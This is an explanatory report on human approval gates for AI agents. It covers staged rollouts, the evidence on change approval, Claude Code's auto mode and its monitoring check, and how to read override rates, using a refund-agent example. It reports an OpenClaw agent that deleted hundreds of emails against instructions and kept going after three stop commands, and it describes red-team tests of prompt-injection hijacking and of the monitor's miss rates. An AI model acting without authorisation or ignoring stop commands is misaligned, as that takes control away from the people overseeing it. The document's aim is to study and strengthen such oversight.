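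### Releasing in stages

A limited release reduces the harm from problems that the tests missed. IMDA suggests restricting who can use the agent at first, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, restricted all three when it introduced coding assistants. It rolled out Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026.

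In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. They could not connect the assistants to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to other software. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and monitoring, tried out a safer route to approved MCP servers and had testers attack its safeguards. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published its account. It extends the assistants to developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors. MCP access is opening separately, starting with the design tool Figma.

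GovTech also changed its controls in response to the first phase. It simplified access to MCP servers, which had required complicated software on each developer's machine. Because constant approval requests burdened developers, it also let them run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where some commands no longer need approval. The sandbox gives agents more autonomy, so it would be a Tier 3 change under AWS's scheme. IMDA describes the phases but gives no incident figures, so it is unclear how much harm the phased approach prevented.

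Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose a four-stage sequence for introducing a control layer such as VeriWeave, but they did not test it in an organisation. With some changes, the sequence also suits a new agent.

| Stage | What the control layer does | A version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records agents' actions without blocking any | Staff decide every request, and the retailer records their decisions |
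| Shadow | Works out what it would decide, while people examine differences from existing practice | The agent also decides every request but cannot pay, and staff examine disagreements |
| Selective enforcement | Allows or denies well-understood actions and sends unclear ones to people | The agent handles one simple type of claim, such as parcels the courier admits losing |
| Broad enforcement | Covers more actions as people come to understand its decisions, the review load and how to handle incidents | The agent handles all 10,000 requests, with reviewers still approving refunds above £50 |

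A control layer in shadow mode cannot stop a bad action, because the agents it monitors keep acting as they did before. Shadow mode is much safer for the refund agent, since staff still make every decision. One week would provide 10,000 real cases, over 30 times as many as the test of 300. Staff make mistakes too, so when they and the agent disagree, someone has to work out which was right.

The retailer might then give the agent 5% of requests, or 500 a week. About 400 of these would go without review, so the most the agent could wrongly pay would fall from £400,000 a week to £20,000. The retailer should choose the 5% by customer. If it chose individual requests at random, a customer who claimed £49 four times in a month would probably reach the agent once at most, and the retailer would miss the pattern until the full release. It should also decide in advance which results would justify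 the next stage, as Jönsson and colleagues recommend.

A gate can also be a waiting period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic, the company he heads. In one experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making later models more capable). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

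Engineers can tune a model to pass a test, but not to get through a fixed wait sooner. But a wait improves safety mainly if people use it to examine the model and can extend it when they find a problem. Anthropic announced the policy on 30 November 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether it works.

### Whether approval makes releases safer

AWS warns that heavy approval processes slow routine work and that teams bypass them in emergencies. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues expect the same when reviewers have too many low-risk cases, and also expect some teams to start approving mechanically. If they are right, a stricter gate could leave an organisation with less control than a moderate one.

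The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme on how organisations build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people and grouped them by how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes caused a failure that needed fixing.

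In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an external body, such as a change advisory board. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data supported one explanation of how approval could backfire, which is that extra approvals slow releases, so teams put more changes into each one, and a larger release can do more damage when it goes wrong.

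These results are weaker evidence against approval than they appear. Two of the four measures concern speed, so an approval process that delayed releases could make respondents "low performers" without making their changes more dangerous. Only 12% of respondents, or roughly 120 people, were in that group. The survey also cannot separate cause from effect. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after problems with releases, so some of the low performers may have set up their boards because their software was already failing.

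The finding on failed changes avoids the first problem, but DORA counted a change as failed only if it degraded the service and needed a remedy. A change that leads an agent to pay false claims might never be counted if the agent still pays promptly and without technical errors. A board could also prevent a rare disaster without noticeably lowering the average failure rate.

Other sources report findings similar to DORA's. *The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability, business results or failure rates. It did find that effective change management correlated strongly with availability. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, found change advisory boards largely ineffective as a control.

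Defenders of release gates can reply that these findings count against treating every change alike, and that scrutiny should rise with risk. DORA's own *Streamlining change approval* gives similar advice. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, and recommends peer review and automated tests for ordinary changes, with extra scrutiny for high-risk ones. It also recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency, which removes much of the reason to bypass it.

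There is less evidence for the reply than against blanket approval. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the 2018 book *Accelerate*, reports that outside approval of all changes correlated with worse performance, while approval of only high-risk changes had no significant correlation. That suggests tiering avoids most of the performance loss associated with approval, but does not show that tiering prevents failures. The 2019 result is also a problem for the reply, because it concerned approval of significant changes, which is roughly what AWS asks for in Tier 3.

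Who approves changes may matter more than how many need approval. DORA objects to boards that are too far from the work to understand a change. AWS's top tier relies on the technical lead and the business owner, who should know the agent well. When the retailer considers raising the £50 limit, the refunds manager has to decide how much money the retailer will risk without review, and code review cannot settle that. DORA still sees a role for boards in such decisions, where an organisation has to weigh speed against business risk. It also found that people with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, so publishing the tiers may itself help.

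AI coding tools add to the pressure on approvers. In *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) concluded from nearly 5,000 survey responses that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports another of the programme's findings, that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. According to TechTarget, DORA had previously linked AI tools to both slower delivery and instability, but by 2025 only the instability remained. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, covered a report by the software company JetBrains in which teams described pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability.

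This research covers people who write software with AI, so it is only indirect evidence about refund agents. But the retailer's engineers probably use the same tools to modify the agent, and they can now produce changes faster than the refunds manager can read them. More frequent and less stable changes make the gate more necessary, but the growing queue makes it harder to rely on human approval alone. It makes sense to automate more of the tests and save the manager's time for Tier 3.

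Tiering gives teams a reason to describe their changes as minor. To reduce this, the retailer can have someone other than the author assign the tier, or base the tier on the comparison of past decisions. Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 edits to the prompt alters 0.5% of the agent's decisions, together they could alter as many as 10%, even though each edit looked harmless compared with the previous version. The retailer should compare each new version with the last one the refunds manager approved, and ask for approval again once the total difference becomes too large.

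## Reviewing a change that removes a confirmation step

A change removes a confirmation gate if an action that once waited for a person no longer does, whatever the team edited or called the edit. Deleting the £50 rule is an obvious case, but many removals look more like a new default, a time-saving option or a routine software update. Each one gives the agent more autonomy, so it belongs in the top tier of changes at the release gate, even if the team changed only one number.

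### Borderline cases

Raising a spending limit removes the confirmation step for every payment between the old limit and the new one. If the retailer raises its limit from £50 to £200, a £120 refund that would have waited for a reviewer goes straight to the customer. Refunds above £200 still wait for review, so people may describe the change as an adjustment rather than a removal.

When a coding agent asks to run a command, a developer who clicks "don't ask again" removes the confirmation step for later commands of that type, often in the middle of a task and without telling anyone. An organisation can't review every such click, so it has to decide beforehand which types of action users may exempt from confirmation and for how long.

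Batch approval is harder to classify. Airlock, a tool that passes agents' requests to a human operator, can collect a burst of requests into one notification. According to Airlock's *approvals and audit*, the operator may decide each request separately or approve them all together. Every action still waits for a person, so batching doesn't remove the confirmation step as long as the operator can see what each request would do. It does remove the step if the approval also covers requests the agent hasn't made yet. If a reviewer approved 40 refunds from a screen showing only their total, the retailer would be wise to count that as a removal too.

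Changing the model can remove a confirmation step even if no rule changes. Suppose the refund agent's prompt also tells it to refer doubtful claims to staff, whatever the amount. A more confident model might refer half as many and decide the rest itself, even though the £50 limit would still apply. The release gate's comparison on past requests would show this drop only if it counted referrals as well as refund decisions.

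Software updates can have a similar effect. Claude Code has an automated check that can approve actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Configure auto mode*, the check used to let the agent upload code only to certain branches (parallel versions of a project). Version 2.1.211 extended this to nearly every branch of the repository in use. Developers who relied on the narrower rule had to add their own confirmation rule to keep it.

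### Approvals that time out

If a confirmation request treats silence as consent, the action can go ahead after a timeout without anyone approving it. Claude Code has a tool that lets the agent ask the user multiple-choice questions, and an update made these questions continue automatically after a period without an answer. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that the agent then proceeds with whichever option is selected on the screen at that moment. The agent may therefore act on a choice that nobody made.

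Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who maintains the tool, explained the change on Hacker News, saying users had told him that unanswered questions were unexpectedly holding up long jobs. He apologised and said the change should have been optional and included in the list of changes. Anthropic reversed it in a later release, so questions now wait indefinitely unless the user sets a time limit.

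Shihipar added that he had not really meant the tool to be a safety gate, but that some users treated it as one. This is a good reason to define removal by its effect, because a reviewer who asked only whether the update changed an official gate would have approved it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists the tool among the actions that no mode approves automatically.

Other products have had the same problem. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported in the forum thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that questions expired even when the user had already picked an answer or started typing one. The open-source agent OpenClaw can still treat a timed-out request to run a command as approved, depending on a fallback setting, according to its developers' design document. Airlock takes the safer approach and denies any request that nobody answers within a time limit,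 five minutes by default.

Denial can delay work. One developer replied to Shihipar that he had left Claude Code working on what he hoped would be an hours-long project, and returned to find it had stopped early on to ask a question. An agent could reduce the delay by continuing with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. The retailer has less reason to worry about delay, since a customer can wait until morning for a £120 refund.

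### A gate that existed only in a conversation

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshots. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it to stop three times, but it kept running commands to delete old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

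Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She was not certain this was the full explanation. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

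If Yue is right about compaction, the confirmation step disappeared without anyone deciding to remove it, so no review of changes could have caught the loss. Testing had not revealed the weakness either, because the test inbox was too small to show what would happen when the conversation grew too long. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had earned Yue's trust by handling that inbox well for weeks.

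Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code can lose a limit in the same way if the user states it only in conversation, and advises putting the limit in the settings instead. An organisation should go further and not count a prompt instruction as a gate for any irreversible action. It should also test the stop procedure while the agent is busy, because Yue's agent received the messages and kept going.

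### Questions for the review

When somebody does propose removing a gate, the reviewer can work through five questions in order.

1. **What did the gate catch?** Count the actions that people rejected or modified over several weeks, and estimate what each would have cost. A count near zero may mean that the agent proposed nothing harmful, or that nobody was reading the requests.
2. **What did it miss?** Have someone independent re-examine a random sample of approved actions. Otherwise the organisation will compare the new arrangement with a perfect reviewer it never had.
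3. **What replaces it?** The answer might be a hard limit, an automated check, an audit after the event or nothing. Test any replacement on actions that reviewers caught and on ones they missed.
4. **Which actions keep it?** Even if most approvals are a waste of time, a few may guard against losses that nobody could reverse.
5. **What result would restore it?** Agree on the measure, the threshold and the person who will act on it before the change. Once staff have moved to other work, everyone has a reason to explain a bad result away.

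Companies that have dropped most of their approvals still keep some. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that let Claude Code's automated check approve routine actions. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou uses the automated check for all his own coding but reads what the agent writes about a colleague's code before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, checks each step himself when the agent works on production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, set the automated check not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

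Anthropic published these interviews to promote the feature, so they are not evidence that the arrangement is safe. But the exceptions are sensible and overlap with IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that should need approval, which include sending communications. Those examples also include making payments, so the retailer would need a good reason to let more of its refunds go unreviewed.

### How Claude Code stopped asking by default

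The best-documented removal of a confirmation step is in Claude Code. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve every shell command and file change. Anthropic introduced an alternative, auto mode, on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions that could do real damage before they run. It checks whether each action is destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems, and whether the user authorised it. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic at first recommended that customers use the mode only in isolated environments.

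Anthropic made auto mode generally available on 10 July. Four weeks later, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the change took effect that day. Customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to consider it. Users who had set a different default kept it.

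On 22 October Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. In the latest versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan.

By the definition above, this removed a gate for a very large number of actions, but many users had already removed it themselves. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule exempting some shell commands from approval. About 5% exempted all of them, and another 43% had rules so broad that Anthropic considers them nearly equivalent. The share of users with an exemption was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

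Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point either turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Auto mode suspends the broadest exemptions while it runs, so the new default added a check for users who had relied on those exemptions and had almost no checks before, but it removed human approval for users who still read each request.

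OpenAI has built a similar mode, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, OpenAI reports that 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but went to the automated reviewer instead. It approved 713 and denied 7, and 3 of those denials ended with the agent stopping to ask a person. The snapshot shows how many interruptions such a change can avoid, but isn't enough to judge whether the reviewer is a good substitute for the user, because it doesn't include how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

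### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure how often people approved dangerous commands under the old confirmation step. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the request.

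The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate the rest of the comparison.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, keeping human review on top of the check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The other 110 commands that the check missed also passed human review.

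Testers also did worse as sessions went on. Even early in a session, they rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more requests they rejected about 5%. The check's rate stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic then examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

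### How far the results reach

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was studying its own product and wanted people to use it with fewer interruptions. Outside organisations did some of the testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the check, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

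Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether planted instructions could hijack the agent. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with no check, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all of the protection therefore came from the models, and the test provides little evidence of what the check adds.

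Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about hijacking. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would limit what the agents can do instead of relying on people or the check to review their actions.

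The testers may also have been unusually careless, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the wrong files. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger, and either way the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would protect a system that matters to them.

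The dangerous commands may have been unusually easy for the check to catch because they were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps that go a little too far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports a test on 52 such mistakes from its employees' sessions. The check missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

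Anthropic found those 52 cases because an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. Some of the nine misses may therefore have been actions that an attentive person had stopped. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" when the stakes are high. It has since strengthened the check, but in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

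The comparison of flagged sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often (6.3 ÷ 2.4), serious harm would be more common in auto mode despite the lower percentage.

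The October extension goes beyond this evidence. Anthropic says that its published data are specific to Claude Code and that people use its other apps for different work. A check that is good at detecting destructive shell commands may not detect an email that should not be sent. Anthropic says it tested auto mode internally and with outside attackers before making it the default, but the published figures do not show how well the check works in those apps.

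### How much more danger the check could absorb

A better check can still lead to more harm if people respond by giving the agent more to do. The experiment's miss rates show how much room there is. Suppose an agent attempts D dangerous actions under manual review, and k times as many once the gate has gone. Testers missed 910 of 1,053 commands and the check missed 116, so equal numbers get through when

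D × 910/1,053 = k × D × 116/1,053, so k = 910/116 ≈ 7.8.

Dangerous actions could therefore rise nearly eightfold before the check let through as many as human review did. This assumes that the experiment's miss rates apply to real work and stay the same as volume grows, and that the actions the check misses are no more harmful than the ones people miss. One database deletion missed by the check does more damage than several scratch-file deletions missed by a person.

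The result also depends heavily on how good the human reviewers were.

| Dangerous actions that people catch | Break-even k if the check misses 11% | Break-even k if the check misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in the experiment | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A value below 1 means that removing the gate lets more harm through even if the agent attempts no more dangerous actions than before. For a team whose reviewers actually catch nine in ten, the change increases harm immediately. Most teams' reviewers probably catch fewer, but few teams have measured the rate.

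Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Nine is more than 7.8, but it measures the time between pauses, and running the same tasks with fewer pauses creates no extra danger. Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If dangerous actions rose in proportion, k would be only 1.25.

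Neither figure reflects changes in the kind of work people give the agent. A developer may start assigning it riskier tasks or leave it running overnight. Approval requests also keep a person near the screen, where they may notice a problem unrelated to any request. The margin still looks comfortable for routine coding when compared with typical review.

### Raising the refund limit to £200

The retailer's refunds manager now proposes raising the refund agent's limit from £50 to £200. Reviewers approve 97% of what they see, and most of it is for modest amounts. On current volumes, the change would have these effects each week:

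| | £50 limit | £200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that wait for a reviewer | 2,000 | 400 |
| Refunds that reviewers reject or modify | 60 | 12 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Requests the agent completes alone | 8,000 | 9,600 |
| Most the agent could pay without review | £400,000 | £1,920,000 |

Reviewers at the gate currently catch 48 incorrect refunds a week that would go unreviewed after the change. If each would have cost the retailer £90, the known loss would be 48 × £90 = £4,320 a week, or about £225,000 a year. Errors on smaller refunds cost less but are just as common, since reviewers override 3% of refunds both below and above £200. Because the two rates are equal, the overall override rate would stay at 3% after the change, and a manager who watched only that figure would see nothing unusual.

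In return, the change saves the time that 1,600 reviews take each week. It breaks even if each review costs £4,320 ÷ 1,600 = £2.70, or nine minutes of work by a reviewer who costs £18 an hour. If a review takes four minutes, the retailer saves about 107 hours, worth £1,920, and loses £2,400 a week overall. Customers may value faster refunds enough to benefit the retailer, but the manager would have to argue for that separately.

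The £4,320 is only an estimate of the loss. Some overrides reduce a refund without rejecting it, so they save less than the full amount, and some may have refused honest customers. More importantly, the figure comes from a period when customers knew that a person reviewed larger claims. Customers who learned to claim £49 could start claiming £199. The monthly limit per customer would cap the loss from each account, but not from people who open several.

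To estimate how many wrongful refunds reviewers miss, the retailer has a second person re-examine 300 refunds between £50 and £200 that reviewers approved. Suppose six of them, or 2%, are wrongful. Reviewers approve 1,552 refunds in this range each week, so they miss about 31 wrongful ones. They catch another 48, which means they stop about 61% of the 79 wrongful refunds. Because the sample is small, the true number missed could be half or double 31. The retailer loses £2,790 on those 31 with or without the change, so that loss does not count against the proposal.

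Without a replacement for the gate, the proposal costs more than it saves, and the decision-maker should refuse it. An automated check that compared each claim with the courier's records and the customer's history would have to stop at least 48 of the 79 wrongful claims each week to match the reviewers. If it stopped 60, wrongful payments in this range would fall from 31 a week to 19.

The check would also stop some honest refunds. If it held 5% of them, reviewers would receive about 76 honest claims and the 60 wrongful ones, still far fewer than 1,600. The improvement would depend on reviewers rejecting the wrongful claims, but they would have more time for each claim and a reason to look closely.

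Some refunds should still go to a reviewer even if the check performs well. The retailer could keep the £50 limit for new accounts, customers who have had another refund in the past month, and any claim that the courier's records contradict. False claims are most likely in these cases, and a reviewer has something to examine besides the customer's message.

The retailer should also decide when to restore the old £50 limit. Staff could audit a random 200 of the newly unreviewed refunds each week and restore the limit if they find nine or more wrongful ones. At the current miss rate of 2%, they would expect to find four, and chance alone would trigger the rule in about one week in fifty. If the rate rose to 6%, the rule would trigger in about 85% of weeks.

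An audit finds a wrongful refund only after the money has gone, so the payment system should also cap the total that the agent can pay each week without review. Before raising the limit on unapproved refunds, the owner should practise restoring the old limit and confirm that an unapproved refund of £51 fails again.

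## What escalation and override rates measure

As the £200 proposal showed, the override rate can stay at 3% while reviewers stop far fewer refunds. Managers like such rates because any approval system can easily produce them from its log. But the log doesn't record how many bad proposals the agent made or how many of them the reviewers missed, and nobody can interpret the rate without knowing both.

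### Formulas and denominators

| Measure | Formula | What the denominator leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Cases passed to a person ÷ all cases the agent handled | Nothing |
| Override rate | Proposals a person rejected or modified ÷ proposals a person reviewed | Cases the agent completed alone, and requests nobody answered |
| Later reversal rate | Approved proposals that somebody later reversed ÷ all approved proposals | Proposals that reviewers rejected or modified |
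| Review time | Time of decision − time the reviewer opened the case, as a median over reviewed proposals | Cases nobody opened |
| Queue delay | Time the reviewer opened the case − time the agent asked, as a median over all escalated cases | Cases the agent never escalated |

The refund agent's 60 weekly overrides are 3% of the 2,000 requests that reviewers saw but only 0.6% of all 10,000 requests, and a supplier might prefer to quote the lower rate. Unanswered requests can also distort the rate. If 100 of the 2,000 cases timed out and the software recorded them as rejections, the override rate would appear to be 8%, even though reviewers had still overridden the agent only 60 times.

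Rejections and modifications should be counted separately, with a reason recorded for each. A reviewer who cuts £5 from a refund has found a much smaller problem than one who rejects a false claim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar distinction for coding agents, between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

The escalation rate counts both cases that a rule sends to a person and cases that the agent refers because it is unsure. The rule accounts for most of the refund agent's escalations, so the rate depends heavily on how much customers claim. If 500 customers a week learned to claim £49 instead of a larger amount, the rate would fall from 20% to 15%, and the agent would seem to need less help. Harder work can raise the rate. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the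 most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The later reversal rate includes only the mistakes that somebody notices. A customer who receives money on a false claim will not complain, so a low reversal rate is weak evidence that reviewers approved the right refunds. Mistakes also take time to surface, so the retailer should group refunds by week of approval and compare reversals over the same period after approval, say 60 days. It can also count how many rejected refunds it pays after a complaint to get a rough idea of how often reviewers refuse honest customers.

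To measure both how long a case waits and how long its review takes, the retailer needs to log when the agent asked, when the reviewer opened the case and when the reviewer decided. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends recording the time of every decision, along with the reviewer and the reason, and monitoring the length of the queue. Without the first two times, the retailer can't distinguish a refund that waited three hours and was reviewed for four seconds from one that a reviewer studied all afternoon.

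In a steady queue, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay, so if 50 cases arrive each hour and 100 are waiting, the average delay is two hours. Staff should include unopened cases when they calculate the delay, because the average for opened cases can be low while difficult cases are still waiting.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

IMDA recommends tracking override rates and response times to check whether human oversight still works. It says a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping (approving proposals without really reviewing them), and a short response time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. IMDA gives no thresholds and did not test these signals.

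The word "may" is important here, as some simple algebra shows. Suppose the agent makes N proposals and a share q of them are bad. Reviewers catch a share s of the bad ones, which gives qsN correct overrides. They also reject a share f of the good ones, which gives (1 − q)fN mistaken overrides. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

override rate = qs + (1 − q)f

The retailer knows the left side of the equation, 3%, but none of the three quantities on the right. Even if reviewers never reject a good refund (f = 0), very different situations produce the same rate.

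| | Attentive reviewers | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad proposals | 60 (q = 3%) | 400 (q = 20%) |
| Bad proposals caught | 60 (s = 100%) | 60 (s = 15%) |
| Bad proposals approved | 0 | 340 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

If each wrongful refund costs £90, the inattentive reviewers let through £30,600 a week. The override rate would also be 3% if the agent made no mistakes and reviewers refused 60 honest customers.

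Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. The override rate would halve if the agent made half as many bad proposals, or if reviewers caught half as many of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, as a possible sign that they are giving in to it. A decline over several months could equally come from a better agent. A decline from the start to the end of each shift is stronger evidence of fatigue, provided cases arrive in no particular order, because the agent doesn't improve during each shift and get worse again before the next.

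Adding review time doesn't remove the ambiguity. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise total cost, including the cost of missed errors. The chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking, but each extra minute adds less. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs somebody later if the checker misses it. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate q is above a threshold:

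q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ q†), and the share of drafts that go out with an undetected error stays at q† no matter how good the AI is.

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 3%, an ideal checker reduces the time spent on each draft from about 16 minutes to 6, and the override rate falls from about 19% to 2%. Both of IMDA's warning signs would appear even though the checking was as good as before.

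Over-trust produces the same signs. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts it was checking contained errors a tenth as often as they really did. It checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved no people, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common over-trust is among human reviewers. Quick approval may also reflect real expertise, which is why Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against judging people by their pace.

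### Re-reviewing approved cases

To tell attentive reviewers from inattentive ones, the retailer needs to estimate how many errors got through. The simplest method is to have a second person re-examine a random 100 of the 1,940 refunds that reviewers approved. If the reviewers are attentive, this person should find no wrongful refunds. If the reviewers are inattentive, 340 of the 1,940 refunds (17.5%) are wrongful, so the sample should contain 17 or 18, and the chance that it would contain none is less than one in 200 million.

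A sample of 100 is therefore plenty to distinguish these two extremes, but it can't show that reviewers catch everything. By the rule of three, 100 clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3% among approved refunds, or roughly 57 missed errors a week. Reviewers who caught 60 errors and missed 57 would have a catch rate of only 51%. About 600 clean cases would lower the possible misses to about 10 a week and raise the lowest plausible catch rate to 86%.

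The retailer probably falls between the extremes. If the 2% error rate from its earlier re-examination held for all 1,940 approved refunds, reviewers would miss about 39 wrongful refunds a week and catch 60. About 5% of the agent's proposals would be wrongful, and the catch rate would again be 61%.

At four minutes a case, re-reviewing 100 refunds takes less than seven hours and costs about £120. A second reviewer who is as inattentive as the first, with a catch rate of 15%, would find only two or three of the 17 or 18 wrongful refunds. Second reviewers should therefore have more time and more evidence, such as the courier's records, and should not know what the first reviewer decided. Mixing some rejected refunds into the sample helps to hide the first reviewer's decisions and also provides an estimate of f.

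Jarmak recommends drawing extra cases from groups where a check is likely to fail, then weighting the results by each group's actual share of cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,940 approved refunds went to new accounts. The retailer re-examines 50 of these and finds ten wrongful refunds, then re-examines 50 of the other 1,740 and finds one. The unweighted error rate is 11%, but the weighted estimate is (200 × 20% + 1,740 × 2%) ÷ 1,940, or about 4%. The retailer should also sample the 8,000 requests that never reach a reviewer, since the override rate excludes them.

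### Planting known errors

Re-review works poorly when bad proposals are rare but serious, because a sample of ordinary approvals may contain none. An organisation can instead plant proposals it knows are bad and count how many the reviewers stop. If the retailer planted 40 wrongful refunds, the attentive reviewers would catch all 40 and the inattentive ones about six.

This measures s directly. With an estimate of f as well, the retailer can rearrange the earlier formula to find the share of bad proposals:

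q = (override rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the inattentive reviewers, with f = 0, that gives 3% ÷ 15% = 20%. This estimate is imprecise, because if reviewers catch six of 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 6% to 30%, which puts q between about 10% and more than 50%. Re-review gives a better estimate of q when errors are common.

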